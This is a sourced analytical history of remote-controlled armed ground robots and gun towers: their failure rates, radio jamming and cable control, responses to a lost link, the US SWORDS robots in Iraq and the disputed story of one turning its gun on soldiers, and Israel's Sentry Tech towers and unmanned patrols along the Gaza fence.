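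The 13 robots averaged 8 hours between failures and were available for use less than half the time. On the usual definition of availability, that means a typical failure put a robot out of action for longer than it had been running. In one of the studies that Carlson used, 94 per cent of failures stopped the job until someone made a repair. But in two other studies, users could fix about two-thirds of the failures in the field.

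The failures had no single cause. Effectors, the parts a robot uses to act on the world, such as tracks and arms, caused half the failures in one study, while the control system caused 54 per cent in another. Carlson and Murphy also name unstable control systems, machines designed for too narrow a range of conditions, short radio range and too little bandwidth for video. Radio range was a particular problem in towns, where walls block the signal. Operators also caused some failures. Carlson found that more of these were slips, in which a person intends the right action but carries it out wrongly, than mistakes, in which the intention itself is wrong. On an armed robot, a slip such as pressing the wrong switch could fire the weapon.

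The military's own trials could also go badly. *ground drones falling apart* (2003), a post on a military news site that draws on National Defense magazine, reports that a 30-pound robot meant to detect chemical and biological agents had an 80 per cent failure rate. Its batteries lasted an hour and a half, cold and rain stopped it, and vibration was "deadly". The post doesn't specify what the 80 per cent is a percentage of, so the figure is hard to compare with Carlson's.

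These findings apply to robots from the early years of the wars or before. Later models were probably better, and soldiers' trust in PackBot and TALON suggests that both were good enough for their main job, bomb disposal. If a robot fails during that job, the team can usually wait for a second one, but a human decision about force is worth much less if the camera fails while the person is making it.

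### American jammers and American robots

Insurgents in Iraq set off many bombs by radio, using parts from mobile phones, doorbells and toys. American forces responded with jammers, which fill the relevant frequencies with noise so that the bomb's receiver cannot detect the detonation signal. Shachtman (2011), in *The Secret History of Iraq's Invisible War*, writes that the Pentagon bought more than 50,000 jammers for over $17 billion, and credits them with eventually denying insurgents the use of remote-controlled bombs.

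A tele-operated robot also depends on picking out a radio signal, and a jammer affects friendly and hostile receivers alike. The problem is worse when the jammer is close to the operator. Suppose a jammer on the team's vehicle is 10 metres from the operator's console, and the robot is 300 metres down the road. Radio signals in open space weaken with the square of the distance, so if the jammer and the robot transmit with equal power on the same frequency, the jammer's noise reaches the console 900 times as strongly as the robot's video. The operator may then lose the picture even though the robot, much further from the jammer, can still receive commands.

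The best evidence that American jammers disrupted American equipment comes from the Navy, which ran the jamming programme for all the services. Route Fifty's *Counter-IED systems jam tactical comms in Iraq* (2007) reports that the Naval Sea Systems Command told industry the jammers could cause the "loss of all communications" in nearby tactical radios. Active radios could also make the jammers ineffective. The command asked for a device weighing no more than five pounds that would let both work in the same place or vehicle.

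The Navy's list of affected equipment covers voice radios, satellite systems and satellite navigation receivers, but not robots. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2009) says the jammers interfered with the wireless links to drones and ground robots as well as with radios. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2005) says the Army was sending 187 cheap robots to Iraq at about $35,000 each, roughly a hundred times the cost of the radio-controlled hobby cars that troops had been adapting. It says one advantage of the robots over the cars was that their signals would not be jammed. StrategyPage rarely gives its sources, but the claim that jammers interfered with robots is plausible, since a robot's radio works on the same physics as any other. How often this interference happened, and whether anyone died as a result, is unknown.

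A team whose jammer blocked its robot had to either risk losing control of the robot beside the bomb or turn the jammer off, which would let insurgents trigger the bomb by radio. Engineers could reduce the conflict by giving the robots and the jammers different frequencies, as long as the insurgents did not move to the robots' frequencies too. Ukraine's ground robots have faced a harder problem, because the enemy jams them on purpose and will not avoid the frequencies they use.

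### Control by cable

A cable avoids the conflict. It carries commands and video as electrical signals or, if it is fibre-optic, as light, which radio noise does not affect. A fibre can also carry far more video data than a small robot's radio, and it works inside a culvert or behind a thick wall. Because the robot no longer transmits, it does not disturb the team's jammers or give away its position by radio.

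The tEODor, a German bomb-disposal robot, could be controlled by radio or through a fibre-optic cable. *Weaponized Talon*, Foster-Miller's data sheet for an armed version of its TALON robot, lists the same two options. *Makers of ground robots ask for better sensors and communication links*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that a TALON had driven about four miles on fibre.

That was unusually far. The tEODor's cable was 200 metres long, while Army Technology gives radio ranges of over 650 metres for Dragon Runner, 800 for TALON and 1,000 for Andros. Two hundred metres is enough for many bombs but may be too little for a lorry full of explosives. A longer cable needs a heavier reel and is more likely to catch on a corner, be cut by a passing vehicle or be run over when the robot reverses. If the cable breaks, the operator loses the control link, as with a jammed radio.

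Twenty years later the trade-off is much the same. In spring 2025 Brave1, a Ukrainian government organisation that supports defence technology, tested fibre-optic control on seven models of ground robot. Ukraine had already used it successfully on small attack drones. According to Euromaidan Press' *TWZ* (2025), the cables defeated Russian jamming but snagged on obstacles such as rocks. Unlike a flying drone, which can lay its cable from above, a ground robot has to trail it through the terrain it has just crossed.

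Radio repeaters, small devices that pick up a signal and send it on, could help when a wall or tunnel rather than a jammer blocked the link. The US military's counter-IED agency paid for repeaters in the 2015 financial year. Blast Injury Research's *Micro-Tactical Ground Robot* says they allowed a portable robot to work in tunnels and culverts, far out of sight of its operator. Repeaters are still radios, so a jammer on the right frequency can block them.

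### When the link drops

Every radio link eventually fails, so a robot needs a way to detect the loss. Normally the console sends a short signal at regular intervals, even when the operator isn't touching the controls. If the robot receives nothing for a set time, its software treats the link as lost and starts a programmed response.

If that set time is very short, the robot will halt at every brief loss of signal, but with a setting of 2 seconds, a TALON at full speed will cover more than 4 metres with nobody in control before it reacts.

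No programmed response is safe in every situation, and a weapon changes the risks:

| Programmed response | Unarmed robot | Armed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stop where it is | Can hurt nobody by driving, but someone may have to fetch it from beside a bomb | The enemy may capture the gun and ammunition, or wait for the soldiers who come to recover them |
| Return to where it last had a signal | Saves a dangerous walk, but may bring an explosive charge back towards the team | Moves a loaded gun past people whom no operator can see |
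| Continue the task | Useful for a simple drive or a search | Acceptable for driving, perhaps; if the task includes firing, nobody can call off the attack |

The automatic return that Dyer described to Scientific American would be a clear improvement for a machine that carries only a camera, as long as there are no people on the route.

Designers of an armed robot must decide separately what the gun does when the radio link fails. It can lock immediately while the vehicle drives itself home. A cautious design would also lock the gun when the video fails but commands still get through, because an operator who can fire but sees only a frozen picture is only nominally in the loop. A robot covering soldiers under attack would then stop shooting when they needed it, but a failed link would not cause a shot that nobody had approved.

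When the link fails, a gun with a human in the loop cannot fire, but one with a human on the loop still can, and it has lost its only safeguard. Without a lock that stops it from firing, a supervised gun thus becomes one with the human out of the loop whenever a jammer, a wall or a broken cable cuts the link. A manufacturer who promises human supervision should therefore also be able to say what the gun does when the supervisor loses contact with it.

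## 2003–2010: armed ground robots in Iraq and why they did not fire

The US Army mounted a machine gun on the TALON, a robot its bomb-disposal teams already used, and called the armed version SWORDS. It sent three of them to Iraq in 2007. As far as anyone has reported, they never fired at an enemy.

### A TALON with a machine gun

In January 2005 Robert Quinn, who managed the TALON business at Foster-Miller, told the Los Angeles Times (*Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*) that troops had asked for weapons on the robots because their comrades were being killed. Manufacturers had also tried for years to persuade the Department of Defense to allow battlefield tests of armed robots, according to StrategyPage's *Armed Robots Roam Iraq* (2007). Foster-Miller and engineers at Picatinny Arsenal, an Army weapons centre in New Jersey, spent about six months and $2 million arming the TALON. Each robot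 cost about $200,000.

*Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)* (Dean and Zecca, 2006), a set of conference slides, gives the most detailed account of how the robot worked. Charlie Dean ran the programme at Foster-Miller and Michael Zecca was the Army's project officer, so the slides promote the robot, but they also list its faults.

The gun sat on TRAP, a motorized mount with its own cameras. The mount could swing the gun 30 degrees to either side, raise it 30 degrees and lower it 15. To aim farther to the side, the operator had to turn the whole robot. The first version carried the M249, a light machine gun that American infantry already used, and could fire it in single shots or bursts. Foster-Miller's sales brochure, *TALON Robots*, also offered a heavy rifle, a grenade launcher and anti-tank rockets.

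Dean and Zecca titled their slide on the controls "Gunner in the Loop". The gunner used a TALON console with added fire controls, and had night-vision cameras and infrared lamps for driving and shooting in the dark. The Los Angeles Times describes a 30-pound control unit with two joysticks, a few buttons and a video screen.

Picatinny's engineers asked for several safety changes. They disabled firing on the move because the mount was not stabilised and a bump could throw off the aim. They made the operator arm and then fire the gun in a set sequence, so that pressing one wrong button would not fire it. The console also had to warn the operator when the control link was getting worse. They added a kill switch that worked even when the robot was too far away to be useful in a fight.

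Late commands had been another problem. According to an essay on the programme in the science-fiction magazine Strange Horizons, the programme's leaders told Noah Shachtman of Wired in an interview that the robot had sometimes ignored orders or carried them out up to eight seconds late. A man walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 11 metres in that time, so the scene could change between an operator approving a shot and the gun firing. The engineers responded by making the robot discard any command that did not arrive right away, which meant the operator had to look again and repeat the order.

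People performed all eight functions in the use of force:

| Function | Who performed it | What limited that person |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Operator, with joysticks | Radio range of 400–800 metres in line of sight, 100–200 metres otherwise |
| Search, detect | Operator, through the cameras | The cameras' field of view |
| Identify | Operator, from the video | Picture quality, and little information beyond the picture |
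| Decide | Operator, or a commander giving orders | The rules of engagement, and what the video showed |
| Aim | Operator, by moving the mount or the robot | No measurement of the distance to the target |
| Fire | Operator, after arming the gun | The robot had to be standing still and the command had to arrive promptly |
| Abort | Operator, by holding fire or using the kill switch | The switch needed a working link |

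The Army required 300 hours of reliability, and two robots reached 527 and 584 hours in its tests. That is far better than the 6 to 20 hours between failures that Carlson found in earlier robots, although Dean and Zecca do not define what counted as a failure. Rain made driving difficult until engineers fitted lens shields. Electromagnetic interference sometimes blanked the video screen, but the testers did not class this as a safety issue.

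The operators had trouble aligning the sights and finding and tracking targets, but further training corrected this. Not knowing the distance to the target also reduced accuracy, because bullets drop with distance and the gunner must aim higher at a farther target. Dean and Zecca planned to add a laser rangefinder.

The value of a human in the loop would have depended heavily on the mission. In one of the Army's scenarios, the robot watched part of a base's perimeter for two to eight hours, mainly to give early warning, and the operator could normally see the robot directly. The operator might have minutes to study an approaching figure and could ask a commander what to do. In another scenario, the robot went ahead of soldiers into the ground floor of a building and could kill "hostile personnel" there. If it entered a room full of people, the operator might have a second or two to decide.

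### Eighteen robots become three

The website DefenseReview wrote about an armed TALON in March 2003, according to Strange Horizons. Bruce reports in Small Arms Review that Staff Sergeant Santiago Tordillos showed SWORDS at the Army Science Conference in Florida in December 2004. The Army then announced that it would send the robots to Iraq early the next year. The Los Angeles Times reported that 18 would go in March or April 2005. In March, DefenseReview's *Robo-Soldier Ready for Combat Deployment to Iraq for Urban Warfare/CI Ops* (2005) reported that all 18 were still expected to deploy that month or the next.

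No armed SWORDS robots had arrived in Iraq by January 2006, when the Army showed one at a car exhibition in Washington. A sergeant there said deployment was likely that year if the tests succeeded (Gilmore, 2006, *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'*). In May, Dean and Zecca promised delivery to combat units "this summer".

Safety testing explains at least part of the delay. Zecca admitted that it "has been a struggle", Magnuson reported in the National Defense article *First armed ground robot readied for deployment*. The goal was a robot that fired only when its user intended it to. By then, Zecca hoped to send up to 83 robots, pending the Pentagon's approval.

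The Army sent three armed robots to Iraq. Shay's *Pandora's Box* (2010) dates their arrival to June 2007, and StrategyPage's *The Cylons Among Us* (2007) says they went to the 3rd Brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division. StrategyPage also reports that the brigade's commander asked for twenty more. It names no source, and no better evidence for the request has turned up, but it could still be true, since a commander might well want more guns that a soldier can fire from behind a wall. StrategyPage guesses that the Army was keeping quiet about the robots so that the Iraqis would not learn how to deal with them, but the Army may simply have had little to report.

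The robots stayed in fixed positions behind sandbags. In *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, Quinn told Magnuson that this was because senior Army leaders had not been comfortable with combat missions, for safety reasons. If a mobile weapon cannot be mobile, he asked, "why not just put it on a tripod". Magnuson's later column, *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, attributes the order to the battlefield commander and says soldiers weighed the robots down with sandbags. The two accounts may describe the same decision at different levels of command.

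Duane Gotvald, deputy manager of the military's joint office for robots, later told Popular Mechanics that the 3rd Infantry Division had used SWORDS for surveillance and guard duty, and that the robot had not yet used its machine gun in combat (quoted in full in Shay). Caution explains why the robots were kept in fixed positions, but perhaps not entirely why they never fired. A gun that stays at a guarded position has a target only if an attacker comes within its arc.

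Quinn described a further obstacle as a chicken-and-egg problem. The Army had no tactics for armed ground robots, and units could not develop them until they had enough robots to train with. *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007), a post on Military.com, quoted an Army spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel William Wiggins, as saying that limited funding was holding up 80 robots the Army had already approved. Magnuson found in 2008 that the responsible office had not requested the money, and Gotvald confirmed that SWORDS was "not currently funded".

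Strange Horizons reports that Foster-Miller later claimed the military had never planned to buy more than three robots, but Wiggins's statement contradicts this. The Army had approved the other 80 under an urgent request, which is quicker than the normal route but does not create a lasting programme. According to slides from a 2008 conference of the NDIA, an American defence-industry association, the Department of Defense had no recognised requirement for armed ground robots outside Future Combat Systems, the Army's modernisation programme.

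### Did a robot turn its gun on American soldiers?

The best-known story about SWORDS is that one of the robots in Iraq aimed its gun at American troops. The story began in April 2008 at RoboBusiness, a conference in Pittsburgh. Kevin Fahey, the Army executive in charge of ground combat systems, was asked why the Army had stopped using the robots as planned. Popular Mechanics reported that he replied, "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move".

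Two days later, The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* described the robots as swivelling round and apparently trying to aim at the soldiers beside them. The article was partly a joke, with references to "droid assassins" and a "rebellion", and Gizmodo's *Combat Robot Attempts Rebellion Against Human Masters* took the same tone. But Fahey's quoted words do not mention a soldier in front of the gun or which way it moved. According to Magnuson, who also reported Fahey's talk, Fahey said that the turret moved without a command and that the gun never fired by itself, but that "everybody lost confidence in it" anyway.

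Foster-Miller called the story an "urban legend". Its spokeswoman, Cynthia Black, said there had been only three uncommanded movements, all before the robot passed its safety certification in 2006. Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* attributes them to a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a burnt-out motor that let a robot slide backwards down a hill. The company said it had since double-soldered the connections and added backup circuits. Fahey himself told Wired's Danger Room blog that "SWORD is still deployed", and Engadget also carried the correction. Popular Mechanics published a second article to correct the record.

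The correction leaves some questions unresolved. Foster-Miller had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and Fahey's email about deployment did not withdraw his remark about the gun. Magnuson's later column also describes an incident that doesn't fit the company's account very well. During a demonstration for senior officers "shortly before deployment", one robot's chassis moved without a command. The robots left for Iraq in 2007, so this could have happened after the certification. Alternatively, Magnuson may have been retelling one of the three known faults and dating it too late.

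The gun mount turned only 30 degrees each way, so it could not have pointed the gun at people behind the robot unless the chassis also turned. According to an essay in Strange Horizons, the mount used encryption and would not activate until it had received a long authentication code, while the TALON underneath was much simpler. The essay suggests that radio interference could therefore have moved the vehicle but not fired the gun. This is conjecture, and interference was not among the three causes that Foster-Miller named.

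The robot made at least three uncommanded movements during development in the United States, and these or a later one made officers distrust it. There is no good evidence of an uncommanded movement in Iraq. Nobody has produced a witness to a robot aiming at American soldiers, and no account describes a robot firing by itself. The story that the Army withdrew the robots over such an incident is also wrong, because they were still in Iraq when it appeared.

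The officers had reason to worry even without the embellishments. If a loaded robot lurches while soldiers are walking past it, the requirement for a human to fire still applies, but the soldiers' safety depends on every other safeguard working. Fahey warned that one serious accident could keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years. He also said that the urgent request had led to rushed development without thorough engineering.

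### The argument over fielding them

Shay's paper makes the most careful case against using armed ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan. Shay, an Army lieutenant colonel, wrote it as a student at the Naval War College, so it gives her own views and not official policy. She considered only tele-operated robots with a human in the loop and still concluded that commanders should not use them.

She argues that armed robots would make unlawful killings more likely. Many insurgents wore no uniform and behaved like civilians most of the time, and even soldiers on the scene sometimes misjudged them. An operator has only the robot's limited sensors to go by. Radio range is short in towns, so the operator may be only a few dozen yards from the robot and have to watch for nearby danger while studying the screen.

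Supporters thought distance would improve the operator's judgement, because somebody out of the line of fire can take longer to decide. The NDIA slides call this "tactical patience". Joseph Dyer of iRobot said "a robot can shoot second", according to Strange Horizons. A soldier who sees a man reach into his coat may fire in self-defence, whereas an operator can wait to see whether he takes out a gun or a telephone, risking only the robot. The slides add that the operator could challenge someone through a loudhailer on the robot before shooting.

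Both arguments are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on the job. A guard with an unobstructed view of an empty field gains more from extra time than he loses from a mediocre camera picture. In a crowded room, the poor picture could easily matter more, especially if the operator is also protecting other soldiers and cannot wait. A test could put soldiers and robot operators through the same staged encounters, some with armed attackers and some with civilians, and count wrong shots and missed threats. The Army had soldiers try SWORDS in a mock battle, in building searches and at checkpoints, but Dean and Zecca report no such comparison.

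Supporters also claimed that SWORDS improved marksmanship. Quinn said that a soldier who could hit a basketball at 300 metres could hit a nickel with SWORDS. Tordillos explained that recoil and breathing do not disturb a machine's aim. Quinn's comparison is a sales pitch, but a steady mount does improve accuracy, and fewer stray bullets would protect bystanders. Shay's objection, however, is about identifying targets, and a more accurate gun is also more likely to hit someone who has been wrongly identified.

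Shay next argues that sending an armed robot into a family's home would go against American counterinsurgency doctrine, which held that troops had to protect civilians, respect their dignity and win their trust, even at greater risk to themselves. If the machine opened fire there, she writes, Iraqis would conclude that Americans would rather risk innocent lives than their own. This would be a serious objection to the Army's room-clearing scenario even if the operator never made a mistake. It applies much less to a robot guarding a base, which is roughly what the three in Iraq were doing.

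Her argument from the military profession is weaker. She argues that soldiers may inflict harm because they accept the risk of suffering it, so using a robot purely to avoid that risk removes their justification. Taken literally, this would also count against artillery and perhaps body armour. Her claim that it is wrong to shift danger from soldiers to civilians is stronger, but armed robots do that only if they lead to more mistakes, which is the subject of her argument about sensors.

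Shay also worries about temptation, citing an anonymous military survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq in 2006. Only about 40 per cent agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted mistreating them or damaging their property. She concludes that it would be premature to give such troops a weapon that distances them further from the consequences. The survey is alarming, but it did not cover robots, so it cannot show that operators would behave worse than riflemen. A robot's video could make abuse easier to prove, if the Army recorded it.

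Shay also rejects the comparison with armed Predator drones. A drone can reach a remote target that ground troops cannot, whereas a ground robot's operator is already nearby, has a rifle, and could probably approach more quietly than the robot. Nor would the robots save money by reducing the number of soldiers, because each one still needed its own operator.

Other critics doubted that SWORDS could survive in a town. *Gun-toting robots*, an article in National Defense, repeats their objections that a child could defeat the robot with a baseball bat or a blanket, and that insurgents could throw it into a truck and keep the gun. When the Los Angeles Times asked what would happen if the enemy captured a robot and its console, an Army manager declined to comment.

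### Soldiers who armed their own robots

While the Army was testing SWORDS, some soldiers in Iraq apparently built a cruder weapon themselves. The MARCBOT is a small four-wheeled scout with a camera, based on hobby radio-controlled cars. StrategyPage (2005) gives its price as $8,000 and says that soldiers mostly used it to look for roadside bombs. Peter W. Singer's book on military robots describes a soldier who fixed explosives to one, drove it towards insurgents and blew them up along with the robot. In Chronogram's *The Next Warrior*, Singer compared this to how airmen in the First World War began dropping bombs from observation aircraft.

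Warrior Lodge's *MARCbot*, an unsigned web page, gives a fuller version of the story. It says a unit attached Claymores, mines that spray steel balls in one direction, to its robots and sent them ahead when it suspected an ambush. It also calls the MARCBOT the first ground robot "to draw blood in Iraq". The page may be retelling Singer, so it is not independent confirmation. StrategyPage wrote in 2007 that troops were using small robots to carry remotely detonated explosives to targets under enemy fire, which makes the story more believable but does not confirm it. An Army report or a named witness would be much better evidence.

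If Singer is right, the armed robots that killed people in Iraq were the ones without a safety programme. A person drove the MARCBOT, identified the insurgents on its camera and set off the charge, so a human was in the loop, as with SWORDS. But nobody had tested whether a stray radio signal could detonate the mine, and the operator presumably got no warning if the radio link was failing. The soldiers who used it would otherwise have walked into the ambush themselves, and they may have judged an untested weapon to be the smaller risk.

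### MAARS

Foster-Miller's parent company, QinetiQ, soon had a successor to SWORDS, the Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System (MAARS). It carried a heavier machine gun, the M240B, and four 40-millimetre grenade launchers. QinetiQ advertised it as safer and easier to control than SWORDS.

Strange Horizons reports that the first MAARS went to Iraq for field testing on 4 June 2008. No other source supports this, and Shay, writing more than two years later, still describes a combat test of MAARS as yet to happen. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory funded MAARS, and Magnuson places it at a 2010 demonstration in a mock village at Fort Benning, Georgia, where it drove out and provided covering fire without exposing any troops, as its makers had intended. According to Communications of the ACM, QinetiQ was also among four companies whose robots fired machine guns at pop-up targets at Fort Benning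 in October 2013.

Demonstrations did not lead to orders. Almost a decade after SWORDS reached Iraq, Magnuson found no armed ground robots in the American inventory and no established programme to buy any. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, cites practical objections: a gun makes a small robot top-heavy, all-round cameras are expensive, and an enemy can jam the link. Policy on autonomous weapons cannot explain why the Army lost interest in SWORDS, because the Department of Defense did not issue its directive on the subject until 2012.

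Officials had promised from the beginning that SWORDS would fire only when a soldier pressed the button, and the commanders who ordered it placed behind sandbags had no evidence that it had ever fired without that command. Keeping a soldier in control of the gun did not solve two other problems: the commanders did not trust the robot to stay still when nobody was driving it, and the Army had not worked out how soldiers should fight alongside it.

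## 2007–2023: remote-controlled guns and patrol vehicles around Gaza and in the West Bank

While the US Army kept three armed robots behind sandbags in Iraq, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) was putting remote-controlled machine guns in towers along the fence around Gaza. The American robots sat idle partly out of fear that they would lurch towards the soldiers beside them, which a gun in a tower can't do. Israeli operators fired the tower guns with an officer's permission, and killed people.

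### The towers

Rafael, a state-owned Israeli arms company, developed the system and calls it Sentry Tech. Its Hebrew name, Roeh-Yoreh, means "Sees-Fires". Cook (2010) calls it "Spot and Shoot" in *Remote-controlled killing*, a sharply critical article.

Each armoured tower is about 5 metres high and 2 metres across, according to StrategyPage (2010). The machine gun stays under cover at the top until an operator opens the tower and brings the gun out. The tower has cameras, and the gun has its own camera, which works at night and can magnify the image in the crosshairs. *FemBots Roam The Desert* (StrategyPage, 2010) adds that the army fitted a radar for foggy days.

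Press accounts give different dates for the system. StrategyPage says the towers were designed in about 2004 and installation began in about 2006, whereas Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says* gives 2008 as the year they entered service. Cook writes that operators could only watch at first and gained the ability to fire later. The army may have built the towers first and armed them in stages, which would explain the different dates.

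The number of towers is also uncertain. StrategyPage calculates from the 2,000-metre range of a 12.7 mm gun that 16 or 17 towers could cover the whole 51-kilometre border. Some towers carried a 7.62 mm gun with a range of 800 metres, and covering the border with those alone would take at least 32. Cook describes a gun every few hundred metres, which would mean a hundred or more.

Fibre-optic cables reportedly connect the towers to control rooms. The guns stay in one place, so the cables do not snag as they do when trailed behind a ground robot, but the equipment at both ends is still exposed.

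### From alert to shot

NPR's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* describes the control room at Nahal Oz, a base beside the border, some time after the 2014 war. The operators, whom the Israeli press calls lookouts, were all women. Each had three screens with five views apiece. If she divided her attention equally, each view would get four seconds a minute, so it helps to direct her attention. Sensors on the fence do part of this through what engineers call cueing, in which an alert directs a person or a camera to a particular spot.

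Together, the accounts by NPR, StrategyPage and Cook show roughly how an engagement proceeds. The operator notices someone approaching the fence, either from an alert or from movement on the screen. She zooms in and switches between colour, black-and-white and thermal pictures. She marks the spot with a red diamond, which sets off a siren in the room and puts the position on a shared map. The information goes up the chain of command, or out to soldiers in the field, who may respond themselves. If an officer authorises fire, the operator opens the tower, brings out the gun, aims it with a joystick and presses a button. Audio sensors on the tower let her hear the shot.

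| Function | Who or what performs it | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Nobody, since the tower is fixed | Nothing |
| Search | Operator, with the cameras | Which of the fifteen views to look at |
| Detect | Fence sensors, radar or the operator | Whether the alert comes from a person, an animal or a fault |
| Identify | Operator, from the video | Who the person is and what he is doing |
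| Decide | An officer | Whether that justifies shooting him |
| Aim | Operator, with the joystick | Whether anyone else is in the line of fire |
| Fire | Operator, with a button | Whether the permission still fits what she sees |
| Abort | Operator, by holding fire, and presumably the officer | Whether anything has changed |

Sentry Tech therefore had a human in the loop by any definition, and usually two. The sensors supplied only a place and a time, so the people watching the video had to distinguish combatants from civilians themselves.

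It is less clear how the operator and the officer shared that task. If the officer had only a diamond on a map and a spoken description, the officer formally made the decision but relied mostly on the operator's judgement.

The army had great confidence in its operators. In Zitun's *The IDF Observers Who Monitor the Gaza Border*, Lieutenant Kerem Aviner, an observers' officer in the Gaza Division, said that an observer "can identify who is dangerous and who isn't". An operator who watches the same fields every day learns who normally works there and notices a stranger sooner than a visiting patrol would. But identifying someone as a member of an organisation takes more information than a camera or binoculars can provide. A soldier near Nahal Oz pointed out to NPR's reporter a man sitting by a motorcycle in an olive grove and said he belonged to Hamas, the militant group that governed Gaza.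 The soldier may have had intelligence about him.

The Israeli newspaper Haaretz visited a control room and reported, according to Cook, that no operator had ever failed to shoot a Palestinian whom the army had "incriminated", its term for someone it has marked as a target. This could mean that officers approved only clear cases, or equally that operators did not see it as their job to question an approval. Figures on how often operators talked officers out of a shot would help to decide between these explanations, but none have come out.

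### The forbidden strip along the fence

Israel barred Palestinians from a strip of land on the Gaza side of the fence. In 2010, Cook described the strip as unmarked and up to 300 metres deep. Israel gave military reasons for the restrictions. Militants planted bombs near the fence to hit army vehicles, and they often launched rockets from the mile or so of Gaza that the cameras covered, according to NPR. Palestinians objected that the restrictions cut them off from valuable farmland and contributed to the collective punishment of almost two million people.

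In a strip like this, the operator can begin by asking whether a distant man has crossed a line. A camera can show that far more reliably than it can show whether he is a fighter, which is what she would need to decide elsewhere. The risk is that she treats him as a fighter because he crossed the line, without establishing that he is one.

Crossing into the forbidden strip did not make a farmer a lawful target. Presence in a forbidden area can be some evidence of hostile intent, and it is good evidence if everyone can see the boundary and nobody has an innocent reason to cross it. This boundary was unmarked and ran through farmland, so a farmer had an ordinary reason to be there and might not know where the strip began.

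The IDF's spokesperson replied in *For second time this week*, a statement from April 2010, that armed groups used the civilians near the fence as cover. The statement also describes a gunman who was planting explosives and threw a grenade at a patrol, so the threat was real. But by the IDF's own account, many of the people near the fence were civilians, which is a reason to examine each person more carefully and to give less weight to where they are standing.

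Familiarity could also lead operators to overlook a threat. On 7 October 2023 a Palestinian bulldozer tore through the fence near Kibbutz Nirim. *Shrinking Gaza buffer zone let terror through*, a report by the Israeli news site Ynet on an IDF inquiry, says soldiers in the area knew the bulldozer, which had ploughed fields near Khan Younis and come within 100 to 300 metres of the border. The inquiry attributes what happened at Nirim partly to the shrinking of the forbidden zone. A wider zone would probably have made the bulldozer stand out, but it would also have taken more land from farmers and put more of them at risk of being mistaken for attackers.

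### Deaths that can be tied to the guns

The best-documented early shooting took place in December 2009. JMCC, a Palestinian media centre, summarised the army's account from the Jerusalem Post. In that account, Roeh-Yoreh fired on four "terrorists" on their way to infiltrate Israel, killing two and wounding a third. Surveillance teams then directed an attack helicopter to the scene, and it "neutralized the cell".

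Cook is probably describing the same event when he writes that the army admitted using the system that month to kill at least two Palestinians several hundred metres inside the fence. At that distance they would have been near the edge of the forbidden strip or outside it, so their position alone would hardly explain the shots. The officer presumably had other evidence, such as visible weapons or intelligence, but neither account includes it, so an outsider cannot check whether the people killed were "terrorists".

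Cook reports that the army refused to give a total and that the Israeli media believed it was "several dozen". He does not name an outlet, so the figure is hearsay, though it may be right. It covers only the period up to mid-2010, when he wrote and the guns had been firing for no more than about two years.

Human rights organisations' counts of people shot near the fence don't show how many were hit by remote-controlled guns unless they record which weapon fired. Someone in a field several hundred metres away can rarely tell a remote-controlled gun from a soldier's. In April 2010, gunfire killed a 21-year-old Palestinian demonstrator in Gaza and, in a separate incident, wounded Bianca Zammit, a Maltese activist who was filming a protest. Cook mentions both but adds that it is unclear whether the army used Sentry Tech against such demonstrations, so neither person can be counted among the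 system's victims on present evidence. The army's firing records would settle most of these questions.

Critics also worried about how the work affected the operators. Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in 2010 of a "PlayStation mentality to killing". Bar Keren, 20, the one operator Cook quotes from Haaretz, called the job alluring but said it was not simple to pick up such a joystick and kill. Keren's account is weak evidence for or against Alston's concern, because it comes from one soldier who spoke to a newspaper with the army's permission.

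### Vehicles that patrolled by themselves

The army also wanted a vehicle that could drive up to the fence and inspect suspicious spots. Soldiers had to patrol on a schedule, and anyone who learned it could ambush them. Captain Avidav Goldstein, who commanded the unmanned vehicle unit, explained in The Times of Israel's *Remote patrol* that the army therefore stopped sending soldiers on routine patrols along the southern part of the Gaza fence. Cameras, the armed towers and the unmanned vehicles replaced those patrols.

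The unit's first vehicle, the Mark I, entered service in 2009. It was a TOMCAR buggy that the Israeli company G-NIUS had equipped with nine cameras, a microphone and a megaphone, and it appears to be the Guardium. The operator sat at a desk with a steering wheel and pedals. Under this system of traded control, she sent the vehicle along a programmed route, which it drove by itself, and took over when she wanted to stop or approach something.

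In its first week the vehicle set off a mine, which damaged it and blew away a section of the fence, but nobody died. Goldstein counted this as a complete success. The damage is stronger evidence that a robot protected soldiers than it was for the bomb-disposal robots in Iraq, because soldiers would otherwise have driven this patrol on the same road and a similar timetable.

Accounts differ on what the Guardium could do besides drive. Cook writes that it could launch ambushes and shoot at targets. The Times of Israel describes the Mark I's work as surveillance and treats a mounted gun as new in a later model. The early patrols may well have been unarmed.

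A related design, AvantGuard, would have left more of the work to software. According to StrategyPage, it had a 7.62 mm machine gun in a remote-controlled turret, followed planned routes, and used pattern recognition to pick out obstacles and people who might be a threat. Two operators were supposed to control a dozen or more vehicles, so each vehicle would get at most ten minutes of one person's attention per hour. For the other fifty minutes, software would search and detect, and a person would see mainly what it had selected. A human could still have been in the loop for every shot, but would have had little chance to notice a threat, or an innocent explanation, that the software had missed.

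According to StrategyPage, the AvantGuard was adequate for guarding industrial parks but not for the desert along the Gaza border. The developers responded with a heavier tracked version that could detect and survive roadside bombs.

The army's plans for replacing the Mark I depended more on the jobs it wanted done than on autonomy. It saw little use for the Mark II. The Mark III, a remote-controlled Ford F-350 truck due in early 2015, was to carry supplies and a machine gun and work along more of Israel's borders. The army had already tried remote-controlled supply runs during the 2014 war, when it sent specially equipped armoured personnel carriers into Gaza. Programmed patrols work well on roads the army built and maintains, but much less well on streets it has just shelled. Goldstein expected driving away from a known route to be much harder because of fallen trees and wires, uneven ground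 and the difficulty of getting information to the vehicle.

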